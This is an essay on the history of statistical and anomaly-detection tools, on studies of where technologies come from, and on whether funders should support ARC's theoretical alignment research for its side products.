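ARC's estimator is too new for anyone to know whether it will stay useful. Four tools have a longer record: Abraham Wald's sequential test, particle splitting, the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest. They date from between the Second World War and 2008. The first two measure or test how often something happens, and the other two detect anomalies.

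### Wald's sequential test

During World War II, testing a new kind of ordnance could take thousands of rounds. An American officer pointed out to W. Allen Wallis, who directed research at Columbia University's wartime Statistical Research Group, that an experienced observer could often see much earlier that a new type was far better or far worse than hoped. The officer asked whether there could be a mechanical rule for when to stop testing. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what happened next.

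Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the question in 1943. They realised that a test that could stop early might save rounds on average, even if it was slightly worse than the usual test when it ran to full length. They doubted they could work out the mathematics quickly enough, so they gave the idea to Wald, knowing they might get little credit. Wald was noncommittal at first. The next day he agreed the idea was logical but expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned to say they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

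Suppose an inspector wants to accept a type of fuze if 5% are duds and reject it if 15% are. After every firing, the inspector updates the likelihood ratio:

Λ = (probability of the results so far if 15% are duds) / (probability of the same results if 5% are duds)

If Λ reaches an upper threshold A, the inspector rejects the fuze. If it falls to a lower threshold B, the inspector accepts it. In between, the firing continues. The thresholds depend only on the acceptable risks of error. If α is the risk of rejecting a good fuze and β is the risk of accepting a bad one, then

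A ≈ (1 − β)/α and B ≈ β/(1 − α)

With both risks at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. Each dud multiplies Λ by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each working fuze multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the first three are duds, Λ reaches 27, which is above A, so the inspector can reject the fuze after three firings. Accepting it takes at least 27 firings.

A test with a fixed number of firings needs about 90 for the same risks. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 52 if 5% of the fuzes are duds and 38 if 15% are. The average is highest, at 71, when the dud rate is about 9%. A single run can still take more than 90 firings.

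Wald's test was theory-first, since he derived it before anyone had tried it. The derivation took him two days, partly because Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already shown in 1933 that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test for a fixed number of observations. Nobody proved Wald's test optimal until 1948, when Wald and Wolfowitz showed that no test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

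According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Warren Weaver, who ran the government's Applied Mathematics Panel, recruited the group in 1942 to help him simplify some British papers on the theory of air combat. He had kept showing the papers to officers until they asked him to simplify them. The group was not formed to work on inspection, so its best-known result was a side product, though of a programme with customers close at hand. The armed services directly requested about half of the panel's roughly 200 studies, according to the panel's summary report for the National Defense Research Committee (1946).

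According to the same report, almost everything about aiming one bomb at a rectangular target followed easily from the equations, but very little did for a train of just three bombs. The panel's mathematicians therefore combined formal analysis with statistical experiments, and did so more and more towards the end of the war.

The sequential test later spread well beyond weapons, for example to monitoring doctors' results for early signs that something is wrong. *Sequential probability ratio test* describes a retrospective study by Spiegelhalter and colleagues that found the test could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before anyone did.

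### Particle splitting and importance sampling

The second tool came from work on radiation shielding. A good shield lets through very few particles, so a simulation that follows particles one at a time uses nearly all its computing time on those that stop inside. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, Kahn (1948) looked for a compromise between many simple particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones.

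Importance sampling is one such compromise. Here it means sending more particles towards the far side of the shield than would naturally go there and giving each one less weight. Splitting copies the particles that are making progress through the shield, without changing the physics. *Multilevel Splitting* (1999) quotes the rule from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris: a particle that enters a more important region "is split in two". Each copy then carries half the weight. For particles that move back, the simulation can use "Russian roulette", which ends half of the histories and doubles the weight of the rest.

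If a shield has six layers, and each stops nine out of ten particles that reach it, one particle in a million gets through.

1. Start with 5,400 simulated particles. About 540 cross the first layer.
2. Replace each survivor with ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight. About 5,400 particles now enter the second layer.
3. Do the same at the next four boundaries.
4. About 540 particles leave the sixth layer, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 540 × 10⁻⁵ / 5,400, or 10⁻⁶.

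Each layer adds the same amount to the relative variance of the estimate, and the total is

6 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 5,400) = 0.01

This is an error of 10%. The simulation has followed about 32,400 particles through one layer each, whereas the direct method would need 100 million particles for the same error.

The example is easier than most real shields because every particle that reaches a layer has the same chance of crossing it. If only unusually energetic particles can cross the last layer, most of the copies made earlier will be of particles with almost no chance of crossing it. The few that do cross may then descend from one or two ancestors, which would make the estimate much less precise than the formula suggests.

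Whether splitting counts as theory-first is partly a matter of taste. Simple algebra shows, without any experiment, that the weights make the estimate correct on average, but the general theory came after the method. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, put such calculations into the framework of mathematical statistics five years after Kahn's memorandum. Dubi, Elperin and Dudziak (1982), in *Geometrical Splitting in Monte Carlo*, were still deriving formulas for the variance with several splitting surfaces, and their model did not allow a particle to split twice at the same surface. By the 1990s researchers were applying splitting to queues, and the method that Parulekar and Liu adapted for language models descends from splitting.

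### The one-class support vector machine

The third tool began as a general question about data. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) asked how to use examples from an unknown distribution to find a simple region that a new example would fall outside with no more than a chosen probability. Any example outside the region is then a candidate anomaly.

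Their method first maps each example x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. It then looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the mapped points from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. For ℓ normal examples, it chooses w, ρ and the ξᵢ to minimise

½|w|² + (1/(νℓ)) × (ξ₁ + … + ξ_ℓ) − ρ

subject to

w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and ρ, together with the length of w, sets its distance from the origin. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training example falls on the wrong side. A new example is anomalous if w · Φ(x) is less than ρ. The computer never has to calculate Φ(x), because the solution depends only on a similarity score between pairs of examples, such as exp(−|x − y|²/c).

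The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1. At most a fraction ν of the training examples fall outside the region, and at least a fraction ν are support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary lies. With enough data, and under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν, so the user can set the approximate false-alarm rate directly.

The approach came from statistical learning theory, the study of how well a rule fitted to some examples will work on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the two mathematicians who introduced the VC dimension, had helped develop both this theory and the original support vector machine, which separates two classes of labelled examples. He also advised against solving a harder problem as a step towards solving an easier one. For anomaly detection, this means finding the boundary directly rather than estimating the data's density everywhere and then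 choosing a cut-off.

About a year later, Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues applied the method to vibration tests of 162 Rolls-Royce engines in *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*. Few engines had faults, and a new fault might not resemble any on record, so it made sense to learn from normal engines. The team's earlier detector grouped engines into four clusters but could not rank them by how unusual they were. The new detector produced these rankings, which went to the company's test engineers.

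The team trained it on 99 normal engines with ν set to 0.1. It flagged 21 of the 23 engines that experts had marked as abnormal, but it also flagged 11 of 40 new normal engines, a false-alarm rate of 27.5%, nearly three times the nominal 10%. The guarantee for new data holds only as the number of examples grows, and 99 was evidently too few. The theory also didn't specify the width c of the similarity score, so the team widened it by trial until the results on training engines and new normal engines looked similar.

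### The isolation forest

The isolation forest is based on the simpler idea that if anomalies are few and different, a small number of random cuts should separate one from the rest of the data.

For example, nine widgets might weigh 10.0, 10.1 and so on up to 10.8 grams, while a tenth weighs 20. The algorithm cuts the range at a random point between 10 and 20. The cut has a 92% chance of landing between 10.8 and 20, which isolates the heavy widget at once. A widget in the middle of the group usually takes several cuts to isolate. If each widget has more than one measurement, the algorithm also picks at random which one to cut.

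One sequence of cuts forms a tree, and the score uses the average number of cuts, h(x), over many trees:

score(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

Here c(n) is roughly the average number of cuts for a tree built from n examples. The *IsolationForest* implementation in Weka, a widely used collection of machine-learning programs, defaults to 100 trees with 256 examples each. For 256 examples, c(n) is about 10.2, so a point that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76.

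Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) supported the isolation forest mainly with experiments. It compared well with the local outlier factor, random forests and a fast distance-based detector on accuracy and speed, especially on large datasets. Its small samples and random cuts also keep time and memory use low. The method is therefore empirical-first, although it started from an argument about why anomalies should be easy to isolate.

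People had been using Isolation Forest for 17 years when *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) modelled the cuts as a random walk and derived a formula for the expected depth of each data point. The paper describes this as the first theoretical characterisation of the method's output.

### How the two detectors compare

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), for several years the standard comparison, tested 14 detectors that need no labels on 57 datasets. None was statistically better than all the others, and the best choice depended on the kind of anomaly. The local outlier factor did best on points that are odd only compared with their neighbours, and the one-class support vector machine did best on anomalies that form clusters. With labels for as few as 1% of the anomalies, most methods designed to use partial labels beat the best label-free detector.

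In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that ADBench is too small and that most of its anomalies resemble random noise spread across all the measurements, which favours simple distance-based methods. Their benchmark has 2,446 datasets, and the detectors learn only from normal examples. The table shows six of the 14 methods and is based on the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for how rare the anomalies are.

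| Detector | Average rank among 14 | Share of comparisons won | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer, a pre-trained neural network | 4.84 | 69% | 1,355 |
| EGMM, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 | 68% | 1,535 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 | 58% | 1,265 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 6.68 | 55% | 1,036 |
| One-class support vector machine | 8.15 | 44% | 370 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 34% | 633 |

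The one-class support vector machine beats the isolation forest on average rank and share of comparisons won, but the isolation forest has the higher Elo rating. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), the isolation forest had the higher AUROC of the two on 18 of 20 well-known datasets.

Training only on normal examples may explain part of the isolation forest's poor results in MacrOData. The random cuts then fall only within the range of normal values, so a new point far outside that range is grouped with the most extreme normal points instead of being isolated. ADBench left anomalies in the training data, so the cuts could separate them from normal points.

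Neither route wins this comparison. More surprisingly, EGMM does far better than the one-class support vector machine, although it estimates the density of the data, a step Vapnik advised skipping. His advice was a sensible reason to try a new method, but following it did not produce the better detector. Both older detectors are still competitive baselines for new ones, according to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

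### Whether useful theory needs a customer

Useful theory may depend more on having a measure of success than on having a customer. Wald and Kahn had both. An officer wanted to fire fewer rounds, and engineers wanted to know how much radiation would get through a wall. These customers also supplied the measure, which was the number of rounds or simulated particles needed for a given accuracy. ARC's work on cumulant propagation went better once it had a similar measure, even though no customer was waiting for the result.

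The one-class support vector machine fits this pattern badly. Its inventors were working on a precise problem, but the work on Rolls-Royce engines came later, and the underlying learning theory was about generalisation, not engines or anomalies in particular.

Extreme-value theory is an older exception. If F(x) is the chance that one observation is at most x, the chance that the largest of n independent observations is at most x is F(x)ⁿ. Maurice Fréchet in 1927, and Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, studied how the distribution of this maximum behaves when n is large. Fisher and Tippett found that, after suitable rescaling, it can approach only three families of curves, much as sums of many small terms tend towards a bell curve. In 1943, Boris Gnedenko worked out the exact conditions under which it approaches each family.

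The people who developed extreme value theory were not trying to decide how high to build a dyke. Emil Gumbel applied the theory to river floods in 1941. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, Dutch mathematicians used the statistics of extremes to help set the height of the new sea defences. The government's advisers chose a water level for the most important stretch of coast that the sea should exceed about once in 10,000 years, a far longer period than any tide record covers.

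The theory makes such an estimate possible by fixing the shape of the curve. In the Gumbel family of curves, each tenfold increase in the return period adds roughly the same height. If the water exceeds 3 metres once in ten years and 3.6 metres once in a hundred, it should exceed 4.8 metres about once in 10,000. But if the true curve belongs to another family, the estimate could be badly wrong.

Even this exception is not entirely theory-first. Tippett worked for the British cotton industry's research association, where the smallest value in a sample mattered because a thread breaks at its weakest point. That problem may well have prompted some of the theory. Flood defence played no part in its origin, and demand for the theory there arose only after a disaster about 25 years later.

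Such cases are all successes, so counting them can't establish how often theory developed without an application in mind proves useful. Wald dealt with the same problem during the war. Officers wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over all the planes that flew, so where the survivors had few holes, a hit had probably brought other planes down. He could correct for the missing planes because he had good grounds for that assumption. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many mathematical theories developed in the same decades were never used.

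## Project Hindsight and TRACES, two studies of where tools came from

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to measure how much basic research contributes to new technology. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons and other military systems. It credited about 0.3% of the key steps to undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation (NSF), traced five inventions and credited about 70% of the key steps to similar research. Most of the disagreement comes from choices the two teams made before counting, and anyone who traces the origins of a detector faces the same choices.

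### How Hindsight counted

Project Hindsight began in July 1965. The Department of Defense wanted to know which management practices made research productive, and how much of the improvement in its weapons came from research it had funded. It also wanted to answer critics, some of whom suggested that NASA and the NSF could supply much of the science it needed.

Teams made up mostly of the department's own scientists and engineers each took one system, such as the Minuteman II missile or the Mark 46 torpedo, and compared it with an older system that did roughly the same job. They then worked backwards:

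1. Study the design and list the parts that used science or technology missing from the older system.
2. Ask the engineers who used each new idea where they got it.
3. Find that person or document, ask the same question, and continue until the trail reaches the originator.
4. Record each step as an "event", a fairly short period in which somebody had a new idea and tested it.
5. Classify the event as science or technology, and note who paid for the work and why the researchers did it.

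*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, lists 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found. It classes 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. The best-known figures come from Sherwin and Isenson (1967), who had led the project. Nearly 95% of the events were responses to a recognised defence need, and only 0.3%, about two of the 710, came from undirected science.

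The counting seems to have been fairly reliable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the larger set of events included about 90% of those in the smaller one. The teams also got nearly the same breakdown by funder, cost and type of laboratory. But both followed the same rules, so their agreement can't show that the rules were good.

The most important rule limited how far back the teams traced each technology. If the older system had used a cruder version of it, they went back only to when engineers developed that system, usually after 1945. They accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935.

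### How TRACES counted

The National Science Foundation (NSF) exists largely to fund research without a practical mission, so it did not welcome Hindsight's early results. It commissioned another study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, and NSF staff worked closely with the researchers. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so chemists can study them.

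For each innovation, a team drew a chart of the research that led to it and sorted the events into three classes. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard to its use. Mission-oriented research served a particular application but came before any prototype. The third class was development and application. The charts go back as far as the 1850s.

The ferrites chart starts in 1895 with crystal chemistry. It continues, with gaps of many years, through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, and ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites first went into commercial use in computers. Across the five cases, non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

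| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly compared with older versions | Five new inventions |
| How far back | Mostly to 1945, for some science to 1935 | To the 1850s |
| Where the tracing ended | After the system's engineering development | When the invention was introduced |
| Share credited to research without a practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

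### How much the look-back period explains

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies looked back over different periods, and TRACES's own figures allow a rough test of this. Of 100 typical TRACES events, 70 would be non-mission. About 70% of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave 21. The other 30 events would be divided between development and mission-oriented research, and only 38% of the mission-oriented research events were that old. Depending on the division, 19 to 30 of the 30 would remain. The non-mission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

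That is a large drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. The look-back period explains part of the difference, and the choice of cases and the definitions must explain much of the rest.

Hindsight's own data also show why a short study period is unfair to undirected science. Results from basic research on an assigned problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while undirected research could take 20 years or more. Fewer than 16% of the technology events depended on science done after 1935. The others drew directly on nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. Isenson, who wrote the final report, observed that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events. People who quote the 0.3% figure often omit his conclusion that the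 study could not be used to judge the long-term value of undirected research.

### Definitions, cases and sponsors

Hindsight's 0.3% depends heavily on how it classified scientists' motives. About 64 of the 710 events were science, but in 98% of these the scientist seems to have been responding to a known practical problem, so Hindsight called the work directed. For example, engineers' trouble extracting information from radar signals led to research on the theory of filters, and noisy propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water. In TRACES, each team classified its own events without a detailed rulebook, and some might have called the same work non-mission. But even if Hindsight had classified all 64 events as undirected, its figure would have risen only to 9%.

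Both headline figures also give every event the same weight. Isenson defended this with the example of the transistor, which would have been little use in a missile's computer if the other components had stayed large and heavy. That argument is reasonable for a single weapon but much weaker across many, because the transistor went into far more systems than most of the other advances did. Isenson acknowledged that an event used in several systems must be worth more than one used in a single system. He also reported that when basic science did contribute directly, its value was comparatively great, so even an accurate count of events can badly understate what science contributed.

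The choice of cases probably matters just as much. Hindsight mostly studied upgrades, and an upgrade shares most of its science with the previous version, so comparing the two leaves that science out. An improved howitzer needed only five to seven new events, and going from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50. TRACES chose new inventions, several of which came directly out of physics or chemistry. Tracing the shipping container would presumably have credited much less to basic research.

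The two studies also stopped at different points. About 60% of the events Hindsight identified behind Minuteman II happened after the missile's development had begun, because engineers kept running into problems they hadn't foreseen. TRACES stopped when an invention was introduced, so it left out any improvements engineers made later.

Each study's result suited its sponsor. Hindsight estimated that the Defense Department had paid for about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion that Americans spent on relevant research between 1945 and 1963, or a little over 60%. The department had directly funded 85% of the events. This result was useful to a department defending its research budget, but unsurprising, since all the cases were military equipment.

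An early version of the Hindsight report described the contribution of recent undirected science as very small. After the NSF and the White House's science office expressed concern, the department rewrote the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. None of this suggests that either team falsified its data, but a sponsor can influence the result by choosing the question and the cases.

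Contributors who keep good records and have a reason to share them are also likely to get more credit in a tracing than they deserve. The Minuteman II team found that companies were usually happy to send reports of their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the staff who remembered the work or had no time to look for the files.

### A cancelled missile with useful side products

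The Air Force's NAVAHO missile never entered service, mainly because ballistic missiles overtook it. Yet Hindsight's teams traced inertial navigation, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines in later systems back to work for NAVAHO. Isenson attributed this to the combination of specific operational goals and freedom to try several technical approaches.

NAVAHO is a good example of a programme that missed its main goal but still produced useful by-products. It differs from ARC's programme in two ways. NAVAHO's engineers were building hardware, and other missile projects needed almost exactly the same components. Hindsight also found NAVAHO by starting from weapons that worked. A cancelled programme that left nothing useful could not have appeared in the data, so the example can't show how often cancelled programmes produce useful by-products.

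### Counting citations instead of events

Later researchers used citations in patents and scientific papers instead of hand-picked events. In a 2017 study, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat examined more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Basic and applied research grants were about equally likely to be cited.

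This design has a big advantage over both 1960s studies because it starts with the funding rather than a successful product, so it includes grants that led nowhere. The answer still depends heavily on which links count, since including links through papers roughly triples the share of grants with a visible connection to a patent.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, also in 2017, measured longer citation chains, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers but cites one of those patents is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier paper, and 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents, which matters when judging a mathematical programme by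 its direct uses.

The length of the citation chain matters here much as the look-back period did in the 1960s. Counting only direct citations misses most of the connections, but a chain of four citations may mean very little, because inventors sometimes cite work they barely used and patent examiners add citations of their own.

In 2025, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy asked which drugs had links to NIH grants that probably would not have been funded if the agency's budget had been 40% smaller. They identified these grants by their low priority in peer review. About half of the drugs they studied, all approved between 2000 and 2023, had patents that cited research from these grants, but only about one in 40 had a patent that came directly from such a grant. This gap is another reason not to rely on direct links alone.

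### The same choices applied to a linear probe

The probes that now help monitor commercial language models have far fewer parts than a missile, but the credit for them still depends on how far back one looks. The table lists the steps mentioned earlier, plus one from statistics.

| Years before 2026 | Earliest step included | Who gains credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Probes combined with cascades to monitor language models (2025) | Researchers and engineers, mostly at AI companies |
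| 10 | Linear probes for studying the layers of a network (2016) | Academic researchers who wanted to understand networks |
| 25 | Cascades for finding objects in images (2001) | Computer-vision researchers |
| 90 | Linear discriminant analysis (1936) | Statisticians |

Ronald Fisher devised discriminant analysis to find the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates two groups. If the groups have averages μ₀ and μ₁ and share a covariance matrix Σ, he wanted the weights w that maximise

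[w · (μ₁ − μ₀)]² / (wᵀΣw)

The top is the squared gap between the groups' average scores, and the bottom is the spread of scores within a group. Up to a constant factor, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If both groups also follow bell curves, the probability that a new example x belongs to the second group is σ(w · x + b) for some constant b. Anthropic's probe has the same form, but Anthropic finds the weights by training on labelled examples instead of using Fisher's formula. This is closer to logistic regression, which statisticians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

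Tracing the probe's origins back five years makes it look like an engineering success, and tracing them back 90 years makes it look like a success for statistical theory. Both descriptions are accurate. Fisher's work is also hard to classify, because whether it had a mission depends on whose mission is meant. His example was telling species of iris apart by measuring their flowers, which is a practical problem for a botanist but has nothing to do with monitoring chatbots.

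A study that traced a tool's origins through interviews might miss Fisher. An engineer asked where the idea of a linear classifier came from would probably mention a course or a software library. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science mostly enters technology this way, as general theory and as the organized knowledge in handbooks, textbooks and university courses, by which point nobody remembers it as a separate event.

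The look-back period also matters when judging ARC's record, because ARC set out its programme in 2022 and any tracing done now covers only about four years. In Hindsight, even basic research aimed at a known problem took a median of nine years to reach a design. AI moves faster than weapons development did, but the absence of ARC's methods from current products is still only weak evidence against its theory. It doesn't support the theory either, since most research still unused after four years may never be used.

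### What would have happened otherwise

Tracing a tool's history, however far back, can't show what would have happened without the earlier research. Fisher's discriminant is part of the history of the linear probe, but probes could have been developed without Fisher. Harold Hotelling published a closely related test in 1931, and Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis published his general account of the Mahalanobis distance in 1936, the same year as Fisher's paper. All three methods use the inverse of a covariance matrix to compare groups on several measurements at once. Since the three men published such similar work within a few years, the absence of any one of them would probably have delayed the method by a few years at most. The absence of mathematical statistics as a whole might have delayed it much longer, but we can't tell how much longer from the dates.

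The drug study has the same limitation. It could identify research that a smaller budget would probably have cut, but not which drugs would have been lost. A company might have found another route to the same drug, or other funders might have paid for the research.

Estimating that requires a comparison between similar areas of research, some of which received more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. In 2019, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Graff Zivin found one in the NIH's funding rules, which sometimes give applications of similar quality different chances of funding. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by private companies. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a chain of citations, but the method requires data on thousands of grants. It gives an average for a large funding system and can't be applied to a single small group with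 a single theory.

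## Funding a foundational programme for its side products

Tracing the origins of a tool starts from something that exists, but a funder has to decide before there is any tool to trace. The arithmetic of that decision is simple, although nobody knows most of the numbers. If a programme has a chance P of reaching its main goal, and reaching it is worth W, the value of a grant is roughly

value = P × W + the sum, over all side products, of s × w × u

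For each side product, s is the probability that the programme makes it, w is its value, and u is the probability that nobody else would have made it soon.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a theory programme costs $5 million and might produce three side products. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Result | Chance | Worth | Chance nobody else would soon make it | Expected value |
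|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | 2% | $100 million | – | $2.0 million |
| A fast detector | 50% | $10 million | 10% | $0.5 million |
| A well-posed problem | 60% | $5 million | 50% | $1.5 million |
| A new kind of estimator | 20% | $20 million | 80% | $3.2 million |

The total is $7.2 million, so the grant looks worthwhile. Without the factor u, the detector would be the most valuable side product, at $5 million, but with it the detector is the least valuable. Together, the three side products would be worth $12 million if nobody else would have made them. They have to contribute $3 million for the grant to break even, so if u were the same for all three, it would have to be at least 25%. If u were 10%, the whole grant would be worth only $3.2 million.

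Two well-informed reviewers might disagree by a factor of two or three about a tool's chances or its worth, but they could easily disagree by a factor of ten about u, so u decides most cases. It also tends to be lowest for the most obviously useful tools, because those attract other builders. Probes for monitoring language models are an example. Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) wrote in *TAIS RFP research areas*, its list of topics for a 2025 call for proposals, that as far as it knew, nobody had yet shown such methods to be useful for realistic oversight. By December of that year, Anthropic was running a probe on its real traffic. AI companies had their own reasons to build these monitors, so a grant for one would probably have changed little.

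Even if others would soon have made a tool, having it two years earlier can matter a great deal to its users in a field that moves as fast as AI. But AI models are shortening the wait for any tool with a clear numerical target, as their work in ARC's estimation contest suggests. Choosing the target may be harder to automate, so u has probably fallen more for tools than for well-posed problems.

Side products matter most to a funder who doubts the main goal. If P in the example were 10% instead of 2%, the main goal alone would be worth $10 million, twice the cost of the grant, and the rest of the table would not change the decision.

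### How ARC's researchers describe the bet

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. People would then need a new approach, and he expects they would have months or years to find it, not decades. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that case. He estimates that its work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

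That estimate includes "other smaller paths to impact", which presumably cover side products, but he gives no separate figure for them. They may not need to contribute much to his total. If full success halved the risk (another invented number), a 10% chance of success would reduce it by one percentage point in expectation, more than twice his total. His lower figure makes sense if some of that success would have come without ARC's present work, which means the main goal needs a factor u too.

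Christiano thinks a failure may well show within 6 to 12 months, because ARC is now pursuing a specific technical bet that experiments could refute. This should matter to a funder at least as much as the 10%. If a year's work is likely to expose a failure, the funder can pay for one year and then decide again, which risks much less money than committing to the whole programme.

He also gives a serious argument against the project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that AI takes over anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. In that case, the same people might do more good by improving those methods.

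Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, reported in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and he thought the chance was far lower. But he saw a decent chance that "some neat empirical technique will fall out of the research", much as sparse autoencoders had come out of attempts to reverse-engineer networks. He still thought that following a plan very unlikely to succeed, in the hope of finding something good along the way, was a suboptimal way to work on AI safety. He expected ARC's staff to agree, and to do something else if they were as pessimistic about the plan as he was.

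Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, replied that the best case for the work rested on an outcome between the full plan and a lucky by-product. He hoped for a formal framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which he expected to be useful for something and probably for quite a lot. He admitted that by-products were also part of his motivation.

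Matolcsi asked for an example that didn't first require a way to handle facts a model has simply learned from its data. After talking to colleagues, Hilton conceded that they had come up with only one, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and that they didn't find it especially compelling. The exchange shows how hard it is to put a value on w, even for somebody who has spent years on the work, but it doesn't show that the framework would be useless.

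### A request for a less ambitious programme

In a comment on ARC's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with a background in mathematics, argued that ARC should set less ambitious goals. The overview presents the programme as a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom. These support rare-event estimation and anomaly detection, which in turn support alignment.

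Vaintrob thought ARC was asking productive questions about when parts of a system can be treated as independent, but he saw no strong evidence that the answers could support everything ARC had based on them. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid programs that can be interesting without being the foundation of physics. He also wanted more experiments. For example, an image network has to represent the random texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would describe that.

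He would have preferred a less ambitious, more collaborative programme that improved and tested the assumptions people make when they analyse a model, with new ideas for interpretability and detection as a plausible side effect. This is close to asking ARC to do its research for the sake of the side products.

Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and he conceded some points. He was comfortable defending the view that explanations of networks should be mathematical rather than stories a person can follow. He considered it only a reasonable best guess that they should rest on independence assumptions. He thought the list of formal properties that ARC wanted an estimator to satisfy was probably too specific, and that ARC had spent too much effort on it.

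He kept the ambition. He argued that interpretability based on human-readable stories had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks, and that a sufficiently capable AI will have concepts that people have no words for. He considered experimental approaches more promising overall, but they already received far more effort, and he thought they might all fail for the same reason. This argument is weaker for a funder who can afford only one programme, but sensible for a funder making many grants, because a programme can be worth including when its failures are unrelated to those of the others.

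Hilton also said that ARC should look for concrete cases that would quickly test its intuitions, and should work on problems such as rare-event estimation that don't depend on one kind of explanation. Vaintrob agreed with both points. He objected to judging a young science by whether it beats baselines, since by that standard Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops. He was defending interpretability research, but the argument applies equally to ARC.

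In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob took back part of his earlier criticism. After about three months at ARC, he had thought its attempt to unite logic and statistics rested on a confusion. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that ARC had found an interesting class of questions, and perhaps a missing theory. He still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of ARC's central conjecture to be false or unprovable.

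Vaintrob changed his mind about the foundations only after leaving, and Matolcsi wrote that in 15 months at ARC he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking. A funder who reads a proposal for a few days therefore has little hope of estimating P well. Side products may then be useful as evidence about the main goal, in addition to their own value. An estimator that beats sampling on random networks makes ARC's theory only slightly more credible, because other researchers had reached the simpler versions without the theory.

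### The arguments against, and ARC's record

If a funder wants a detector, paying somebody to build one is usually cheaper than funding a general theory in the hope that it produces one. ARC's record supports this for tools that were easy to describe. The monitors at AI companies, the detectors that EleutherAI tested and the sampling methods for rare outputs all came from people who set out to make them, and none used heuristic arguments.

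ARC's interest in its main goal even held back one of its side products. Wu and Hilton did not try more advanced samplers because they were more interested in extrapolation. That was a reasonable choice for ARC, but a team paid to produce the best estimator would have tried them, and several other groups have since developed better samplers.

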